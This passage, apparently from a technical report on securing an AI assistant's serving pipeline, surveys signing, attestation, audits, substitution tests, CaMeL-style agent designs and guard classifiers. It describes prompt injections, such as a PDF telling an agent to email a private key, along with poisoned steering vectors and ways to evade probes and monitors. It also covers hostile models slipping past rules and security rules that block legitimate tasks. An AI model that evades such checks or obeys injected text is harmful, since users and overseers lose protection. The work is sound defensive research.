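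Most serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A trusted reference server that uses the same random seed adds the same numbers, so it should nearly always choose the same token. Let $\ell$ be the reference server's scores, $g$ the random numbers and $T$ the temperature. If the reference would choose $\hat{t}$ and the tested server chose $t^*$, the disagreement is

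$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Rounding occasionally reverses a near tie, which gives a small $\delta$. A real fault gives larger or more frequent values. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost without error. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were also enough to detect a quantized cache, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The small temperature change was harder to detect in a larger Qwen model when the two servers had different chips. One of the faults behind the 2025 complaints about Claude kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, and the check is well suited to detecting that fault.

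The reference server has to copy the sampling procedure exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that this includes speculative decoding, and that some programs skip the random draw when only one token remains, so the two servers' later draws no longer match. The simplest fix for the example pipeline is to turn off drafting for this comparison and test the drafting code separately.

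The table sorts possible changes to the example pipeline by the retest they need for the guarantee about harmful answers.

| Change | Retest | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, its number format or its cache precision | Full | 3,000 new answers from the whole pipeline |
| Either adapter, its strength or the merging method | Full | The same, before the combination joins the approved list |
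| Formatting vector, its layer or its strength | Full | The same |
| Template, tokenizer or system prompt | Full | The same |
| Temperature, cut-offs or number of candidates | Full | The same |
| Relaxed instead of exact verification | Full | The same |
| Reward model | Partial | Score the saved candidates again, then pass the new choices to the guard and the judge |
| Guard classifier | Partial | Run the new guard on the saved answers |
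| Serving software or type of chip | Partial | Compare tokens with the reference, repeat the sampler and drafting tests, and send some harmful prompts to each type of server |
| Draft model, with exact verification and a file that can't run code | None | Measure speed only |
| Conversion to safetensors | None | Check that every weight is identical |

A partial retest is enough for a new reward model or guard because neither affects how the target model writes its candidates. Scoring saved candidates takes much less compute than generating new ones and gives the same evidence, unless somebody has tuned the new component on those candidates. The operator should therefore keep the saved candidates private.

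Small changes can also add up. An update that raises the rate by 0.02 points is almost undetectable, but ten of them add 0.2 points, twice the example's limit. An operator who relies on partial retests should still run a full retest at regular intervals.

### Hashes and signatures

Once the pipeline has passed its tests, the operator has to show that it is the one answering users. The available methods can confirm which pipeline is running, but not that it behaves well. If a pipeline gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, a perfect proof of identity shows only that users are getting that pipeline.

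A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the record too. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A model consists of many files, and an attacker could combine genuine ones that don't belong together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that addresses this. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format lists every file with its hash, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, and one signature covers the whole list. Verification fails if any file changes. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

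The signing tools are free, and hashing the 16 GB target model takes about a minute on an ordinary server. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalog. According to OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview with Maruseac, the model-sharing site Kaggle has been adding signatures at upload. The interview describes automatic checking by PyTorch and similar software as a hope for the future, so operators have to build the check into their own servers. It should run each time the server loads the files, because a check at download doesn't protect against later edits to the model folder.

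For the example pipeline, the operator can sign its own list of all the local files, the settings and the test report. The server then does not start if anything differs from the list. This ties the test result to a configuration, which the publishers' separate signatures cannot do.

The current OpenSSF format holds one signed claim per file. OpenSSF plans a second version that combines several claims, such as that a model reached a certain score on a dataset or that one model is a quantized copy of another. Sharif has proposed signed quantization records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, but the proposal does not cover methods for verifying behaviour.

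A valid signature does not protect against a fault introduced before signing, as with the poisoned steering vectors that users could recompute perfectly. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured the same weakness in groups of AI agents that pass signed lists of requirements to one another. When an attacker inserted a line before one agent wrote and signed the list, unsafe actions by gpt-oss-20b rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. The signed list was corrupted in all 23 unsafe cases.

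### Bills of materials

A signature helps only if the operator knows which files to check, and a bill of materials lists them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems. They fall into seven groups, which cover the document itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. Each model's entry includes its version, its producer, its hash and the model it derives from. The recommendations are voluntary, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says they are expected to change as the technology does.

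Bills of materials help mainly after an incident. When someone discovers a backdoor in a public adapter, an operator with complete bills can find every affected service in minutes. Most of the effort goes into keeping the bills current.

An AI bill of materials is only a statement by its author. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* generated its bills automatically from public repository pages, such as model descriptions, licences and configuration files, then checked that each was in a valid format. A bill made this way repeats what the publisher wrote, and nobody has compared it with what a server loaded. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lets an author without access to a model file enter its hash as unknown, and states that a bill alone is not enough to secure a supply chain. The group's minimum contents for a bill mention the tokenizer and input and output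 filters but have no separate entries for the chat template, system prompt, steering vectors or sampler settings, so an operator with an alignment guarantee has to add those.

### Attestation and Proof-of-Guardrail

The operator's own start-up check doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator. For such customers, some processors offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it (the measurement) and signs a statement containing that hash, a process called attestation.

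Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an agent's developer really runs the safety filter they advertise. The developer wants to keep the agent private, so the two parts load separately:

1. A public wrapper program, which contains the filter, starts in the isolated area, and the hardware measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent and controls everything that goes in and out of it.
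3. For each response, the wrapper hashes the user's input together with the response, and the hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and hashes the input and response again.

The researchers built this on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1. They tried two filters, a content filter based on Llama Guard 3 and a fact checker. When they simulated cheating, verification failed in all 10 trials where they changed a line of the filter's code, in all 100 where they changed a byte of the signed statement, and in all 100 where they altered the response.

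Generating responses and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking took the user five milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, over 18 times as much, mainly because the isolated area needs much more memory. That is still a small sum for most businesses.

Jin, Duan and colleagues insist that their system does not prove safety and that nobody should advertise it as if it did. In their tests, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so an unsafe response can carry a valid proof. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test answers against it in private until harmful ones get through. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. A flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent bypass the filter,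 so the researchers suggest accepting only agents made of plain prompts that cannot run code.

The users also have to trust Amazon, which measures the program and holds the signing keys, and the outside services that the wrapper calls. In the experiments, both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on such services. The proof covered the code that sent a request to Llama Guard, but not Llama Guard's weights. The example pipeline would have the same problem, because its guard runs at a vendor. The hardware measures only what is present at the start, so the measured program has to check the hash of each local adapter, vector and template when it loads them.

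According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), trusted hardware can show that an output came from a certain program and input. It can also show, for example, that the program fetched a weather report from a certain website, but not that the report is right.

### Auditing training and inference by spot checks

Running a whole large model in isolation is often impractical because isolated areas on ordinary processors have too little memory and support on graphics chips is still uneven. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which training even a small image model entirely inside an isolated area took 211 seconds instead of 7. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but this can add 15 minutes to generating a single token with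 a 13-billion-parameter model.

Their own system, AFTUNE, lets the provider work at nearly full speed and checks samples afterwards. It divides the model's layers (and, for training, the steps) into blocks. The provider records the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer picks some blocks, and a program in an isolated area recomputes them and compares the results. The provider can't safely cheat, because the hashes are fixed before it learns which blocks the customer will choose.

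For Llama-3.1-8B, this made training 18% to 36% slower, depending on the size of the blocks. Storage was the larger burden, at 131 to 201 GB for 2,048 training examples. If the customer samples a share $\pi$ of the blocks and the provider has tampered with $k$ of them, the chance of detection is about

$$1-(1-\pi)^k.$$

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, checking ten detects the fraud about 65% of the time. Narrow tampering is harder to find. When the provider altered a tenth of the parameters at a single training step, checking half of all the blocks gave only a 50% to 75% chance of detection.

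The same system can audit individual answers. If an operator divides a 32-layer model into eight blocks and checks one block per audited answer, the first audit will detect a completely different model. A change confined to one block has a one-in-eight chance of detection per audit, so detecting it with 95% probability takes 23 audits. The comparison must also allow for rounding error, which at 16 bits was large enough to hide a deliberate change to the activations. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for auditing inference, which would raise costs for the many services that run at 16 bits or fewer to save money. The guarantee also fails if someone breaks into the isolated area.

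AFTUNE shows that the provider trained the agreed model on the agreed data with the agreed settings. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data often weakens refusal, so an honest provider could train an adapter on such data, pass every audit, and deliver a model that complies with harmful requests.

### Detecting silent substitution from outside

Customers of an ordinary API get no attestation, so they have to judge from the text they receive which model wrote it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the outputs of 31 commercial services for Llama models with those of Meta's published weights and found that 11 had a different distribution. Such a difference can come from undisclosed quantization or fine-tuning as well as from another model.

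*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models and found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. It tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers. Eleven failed an identity test based on typical responses, and three more deviated substantially. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety test run through a reseller may be measuring a different model. The paper cautions that a match with another model's typical responses is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

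Honest providers also differ from one another, which makes false accusations easy. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests reject a genuine model, and instead compares which software tools the model chooses to call. *API-TAIL* (2026) keeps to text but allows for common differences in settings. It runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is:

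$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, which is large for improbable tokens, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model. If a provider uses an unusual temperature, all the scores shift together, so the method first finds the temperature that centres them. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. A different model tends to produce a few such answers even if it handles only some of the requests.

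The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and a few minutes on one GPU. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated cases. Running a test with 69% power three times raises the chance of detection to 97%. But repetition doesn't help when the test can't detect a substitution at all. The test never detected an older Qwen model from its developer's own platform when that model answered 10% of requests, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

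Even a small share of substitution can break a strict guarantee, as can a few faulty servers. At a 5% substitution share, at least four out of five audits failed to detect the main Qwen substitute.

Model substitution is harder to detect reliably in long conversations, as Tian (2026) showed in *Contagious Fingerprints*. A reseller can use the genuine model for the first turns and a cheaper one for the rest, which saves 52% to 61% of the cost of an eight-turn conversation. The substitute then imitates the style of the earlier answers. A classifier that recognised Claude Haiku in 87% of cases recognised it in only 54% when Haiku had taken over from Claude Sonnet. Tests based on asking the model for random numbers still detected the substitutes, but they wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations, because a long history also changes a model's own answers.

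Tian sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the suspect answer against the results by how typical it is. With four official answers, a genuine reply is the least typical of the five one time in five, so one turn isn't enough to show a substitution. A genuine model would give the least typical answer four turns in a row in only one of 625 conversations. Combining the ranks over four turns detected 81% of the substitutions with 5.6% false alarms, and cost about $0.45 per conversation for Sonnet. The customer needs access to the official model to run this test.

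*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may also recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple classifier that picked out 98% of several common kinds of test question while mistaking 1% of real requests for tests. Tests that reuse ordinary conversations avoid this kind of detection.

None of these methods would reveal a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged. The text-based ones also don't fit the guard in the example pipeline, because it returns only a verdict. The operator can keep a private set of borderline texts, whose verdicts are most likely to change with a new version, and send the guard a few each day among the normal traffic. If the verdicts change, the operator can run the guard on the saved answers from the last full test and find out within hours whether the guarantee still holds.

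## Redesigning the pipeline so that less must be trusted

Every component in the trusted base must pass its checks again whenever it changes. An operator can avoid much of this work by redesigning the pipeline so that fewer components can break the guarantee. The six design changes below do this, starting with the strongest.

### Six design moves and their costs

**Removing a component** eliminates the need to check it. The formatting vector in the example pipeline only shortens paragraphs, and an instruction in the system prompt could do the same. The operator already has to trust the system prompt, so this change leaves one trusted part instead of two. The instruction may shorten paragraphs less consistently than the vector does, and the longer prompt adds a little computation to every request.

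A component needs less trust if an exact check corrects its output. In speculative decoding, such a check keeps the draft model's weights from affecting the distribution of answers. This works because the target model's probabilities define the correct result and the server can quickly check several tokens at once. Few other components can be checked this way. For example, nothing defines the correct output of a legal adapter, so no routine can correct it.

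An operator can limit a reward model's influence by giving it fewer candidates to choose from. A reward model that picks among four candidates can raise the rate of harmful answers at most fourfold, compared with sixteenfold for 16 candidates. Using fewer candidates sacrifices some answer quality, and with four candidates the rest of the pipeline must still keep its rate of harmful answers to at most a quarter of the promised rate.

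**A component can be pinned to an approved version.** If the server loads only files with recorded hashes, the component can still do everything it could before, but it stays the version that passed the tests. Improvements and security fixes must then wait until somebody tests and approves them. A remote service can be pinned only if the vendor offers fixed versions.

**The right to change a component should be separate from the right to deploy it.** For instance, the product team could train a new adapter, but only a release team could sign it for use. The server has to enforce this rule because people can bypass a review process, as an xAI employee did when changing Grok's prompt. The rule slows urgent fixes, and a small company may not have a second qualified person. An administrator with full control of the machine can also get around it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) accepts this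 limit for PunkGo, a small program that records an AI agent's actions and can hold risky ones until a person approves them. PunkGo adds about a millisecond per action, but someone with root access could stop it and rewrite its records.

**A final check should come after every part that can alter the output.** If other code translates the answer or inserts links after the guard has approved it, the user reads text that the guard never checked. The server can hold back each answer until the check finishes, which adds delay, or check it in batches as it streams, which may show the user the beginning of a harmful answer. This redesign is the weakest because a check on free text will miss some cases.

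### Whether the model belongs in the trusted base

None of these moves removes the target model from the trusted base, and researchers disagree about whether it has to be there. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted base, along with the code that runs tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the indexes of private documents. But they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction. If validation caught every bad output, replacing the weights could do no harm, so counting the weights as trusted implies that validation will miss some.

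Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, want the model outside. They argue that a language model receives its instructions and any documents it reads as one stream of tokens, so a document can imitate an instruction. Training can make such attacks fail more often but can't guarantee that they fail. Their design, Trinity, therefore has the model propose actions from a fixed list, such as reading a document or sending an email. Ordinary code then compares each proposal with written rules, and a separate adapter carries out the permitted ones. The trusted base has five parts, none of which contains a language model:

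- a parser for the proposed actions
- the engine that applies the rules
- code that labels data by sensitivity and checks where it flows
- the adapters that run the tools
- a log that programs can add to but not edit

In the paper's example, a PDF contains hidden instructions for a research assistant to email a private key to an attacker. The model may propose that email, but the code blocks it because the key is labeled confidential.

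Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that no output from the model can cause a forbidden action, provided that the checking code is correct and nothing bypasses it. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the hard part is writing the rules for what is forbidden. Their list of example actions includes one that declassifies data. If the rules let the model use it without a person's approval, a hostile model could declassify a secret key and then send it. The paper sets targets for Trinity, its proposed design, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of actions, but reports no measurements.

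Researchers have measured a related design, CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
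2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but cannot use tools.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending, it applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

A malicious email can therefore change the extracted address but cannot add a step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle email, banking, travel and office tasks.

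The rules also block legitimate work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. At least 17 of the others failed because the rules blocked them, and 22 because the model's program didn't do what the user wanted. A better model might fix the faulty programs, but the blocked tasks conflict with the rules themselves. Users could be asked to approve exceptions, but people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs accept this kind of loss, deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

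CaMeL applies its rules to one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that translates the whole program into a finite set of states and checks every possible path before anything runs. In a test based on a company's security team, their tool caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows a gap in coverage, not how often such faults occur.

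Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan before any model processed the screen. The plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to steer the agent down an existing branch of the plan. Rules offer little protection because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning.

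The replacement test gives different results for CaMeL's two models. A hostile quarantined model can corrupt data but can't choose actions. A hostile privileged model can do more. In the version by Nikolaou and colleagues, a value written directly into the program counts as trusted, so the privileged model could write the attacker's address there and pass the rule about recipients. CaMeL protects a sound privileged model from bad documents, but that model must still be trusted unless a rule compares the address with a list the model can't edit.

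Whether the model needs to be trusted depends on the guarantee. Code can compare an account number with a list of approved payees, or a file path with a list of permitted folders. If every payment and file access goes through that code, even the worst model can't pay an unapproved account or access a file outside the permitted folders. It can still make bad choices among permitted actions, so the rules also need limits on amounts and frequency.

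No such code can decide whether a paragraph of medical or legal advice is harmful, because the same sentence about a drug dose may be correct for one patient and dangerous for another, and there is no list to compare it with. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer to the user. Bhattarai and Vu likewise exclude harm done through permitted actions, such as a harmful message sent by someone who is allowed to send email. For a guarantee about harmful answers, the trusted base includes the model's weights, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun say. Trinity's smaller trusted base is enough for a guarantee about forbidden actions.

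### Guard classifiers as reference monitors

If ordinary code can't judge the text, an operator can add another neural network to judge it. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced them after a prototype had resisted thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful questions. Anthropic reports that the first generation increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, and that a public contest found one universal jailbreak.

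*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose first stage is a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations as the model generates its answer. If the score is high, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

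The table compares it with earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
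| One classifier that reads the exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Contestants did not find one for the version with two classifiers either, but experts working outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

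A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refusals may fall mostly on a few users. If biology made up 0.5% of traffic and received all the refusals, one biology request in ten would be refused. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

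Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor is that nobody can tamper with it. An operator can protect a guard's weights, but the attacker writes part of the text that the guard reads. By contrast, a conventional monitor bases its decisions on facts that a user can't forge, such as which account is logged in. The linear probe is also vulnerable because it reads the activations of the model it is guarding. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make a similar classifier miss many harmful requests at one token position. An adapter might therefore weaken the model's refusals and make the probe miss harmful requests at the same time. If the probe's score stays low, the second classifier never runs. The operator should test the target model together with any guard that reads its activations.

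The second condition, that the system always invokes the monitor, failed at Anthropic. Its bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Even a robust classifier offers no protection on a route that bypasses it, so the code that delivers answers should block any answer that lacks a classifier verdict. Operators should also regularly send test requests through every route, including those for staff and contractors.

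Anderson's third condition is that analysts can examine and test the whole monitor. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 is much too large for that, but a linear probe looks more promising. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 values per layer, the probe has about 188,000 weights and needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small language model with 4 billion parameters.

The probe's small size doesn't make it auditable. An analyst can calculate its score for any set of activations, but can't say which texts produce those activations without running the target model. The probe reduces 188,416 values to one number, so the activations can change in 188,415 independent directions without affecting the score. Nobody can tell from the weights whether a harmful answer could differ from a harmless one only in those directions. The formatting vector is even smaller, but reading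 its 4,096 numbers doesn't reveal how it affects refusals.

A small network can be auditable if it has few possible inputs and somebody can state the right output for each. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 cases, and a computer can test them all in seconds. The routine that verifies draft tokens is also auditable, because a formula defines exactly what it should do. A guard for free text has too many possible inputs to test, and nobody can state the right output for each. It is useful protection with a measured failure rate, but it doesn't meet the conditions for a reference monitor.

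### What proof-carrying certificates prove

Koomullil uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, to prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. Each resulting certificate states a property and the assumptions behind it, and an auditor can recheck it without access to the model. The published code covers 22 types of certificate.

One type checks an answer against retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and another model judges whether the documents support or contradict each one. The code releases the answer only if enough claims are supported and few enough are contradicted. Lean proves that the code applies these thresholds correctly to the scores it receives, but the scores may be wrong.

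Koomullil lists five assumptions of this kind that no proof can remove:

- that rewordings labelled as equivalent really keep the meaning
- that judgements of support and contradiction are right
- that the separate claims together match the answer
- that the confidence given to each reasoning step is justified
- that repeated samples are independent

Koomullil has proved in Lean that stability carries through two layers of a pipeline, but the planned proof for any number of layers is incomplete. The summary record meant to accompany each answer exists only as a specification.

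Koomullil tested three types of certificate. In the document-checking test, the system blocked all 264 answers with a planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A simpler method that only looked for contradictions caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 4.4%, so the full certificate added little. The 6.4% came from the best of several thresholds, and at the threshold chosen in advance, the system wrongly blocked 22.7%. GPT-5 helped select the contradictory answers and also judged them in the test, which probably made them easier to catch.

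The second type concerns search, where a system represents each text as a list of numbers. The certificate requires that rewording a text changes these numbers less than altering its meaning does. With one widely used encoder, this held for 30% of 209 short questions and all 64 longer paragraphs. Even for the paragraphs, the certificate poorly predicted which rewordings would change the search results.

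The third test is closest to Trinity. An agent worked with files, and Lean-checked code compared each proposed action with rules about location, age, ownership and the number of deletions. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, because GPT-5 had refused almost all the malicious instructions in an early trial. The code blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The main hypothesis, that the code would block at least 95%, was therefore not supported. The code wrongly blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar actions, but with so few cases the false-block rate could still be as high as 39%.

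The proof held in all six failures, because none of those actions broke a rule Koomullil had written. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and one moved a recent file, which no rule prohibited. Lean can show that code enforces its rules, but people still have to decide whether the rules are right. For the example pipeline, proofs would be most useful for the code that verifies draft tokens, limits the reward model and checks hashes, since each has a short, exact specification.

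### The example pipeline redesigned

The operator of the customer-service assistant can now apply the six moves to the guarantee of at most one harmful answer in 1,000:

1. Delete the formatting vector and ask for short paragraphs in the system prompt.
2. Delete the stranger's legal adapter. Add examples of legal vocabulary to the operator's own training data and train one adapter on both subjects.
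3. Merge that adapter into the target model, quantize the result and test it as one file.
4. Keep exact verification, and store the draft and reward models in a format that can't run code.
5. Reduce the number of candidates from 16 to four.
6. Measure the guarantee with the guard switched off, then run the service with it on. Let the guard only replace an answer with a fixed message.
7. Put the weights, template, tokenizer, system prompt and settings on one list that two people must sign, and have the server refuse anything that doesn't match.

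The sixth step takes the guard out of the trusted base for harmful answers. At worst, the guard would approve everything, and the service would then perform as it did in the test. The guarantee therefore holds even if the vendor updates the guard without notice, although a bad update could block harmless answers. If the target model can't meet the limit without the guard, the guard has to stay in the trusted base, and the operator should insist on a fixed version.

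| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Inside | Inside, with the adapter merged in |
| Product adapter | Inside | No separate file |
| Legal adapter | Inside | Removed |
| Formatting vector | Inside | Removed |
| Draft model, in a safe format | Outside | Outside |
| Reward model, in a safe format | Bounded, up to 16 times the rate | Bounded, up to four times the rate |
| Guard classifier | Inside, because the tests relied on it | Outside |
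| Template, tokenizer, system prompt and sampler settings | Inside | Inside, on the signed list |
| Serving software, including the verification and selection code | Inside | Inside |
| Start-up check and signing keys | Not present | Inside |

Under the new design, the operator can no longer change an adapter without rebuilding and retesting the whole model. Because the reward model is untrusted, testing also takes about four times as many answers as it would without one. If that is too much testing, the operator can remove the reward model and return a single answer.

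The redesign shrinks the trusted base by only about 1% in bytes, because nearly all of the base is the target model. It does more to reduce the number of parties who can break the guarantee. The product team, the stranger who made the legal adapter, the guard's vendor and anyone who could write to the model folder can no longer break it alone. The target model's developer, the suppliers of the serving software and the server's administrators still can, as can the two signers if they act together.

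If the operator later lets the assistant issue refunds, that feature needs its own guarantee, for example that a refund never exceeds the price paid and always goes to the original card. A short program can check both conditions against the order records. The trusted base for refunds then excludes the target model and consists of that program, the order records, the payment credentials and whatever prevents the assistant from reaching the payment system another way. A hostile model could still refund every eligible order in full, so the program should also limit the daily total and require a person to approve larger amounts.
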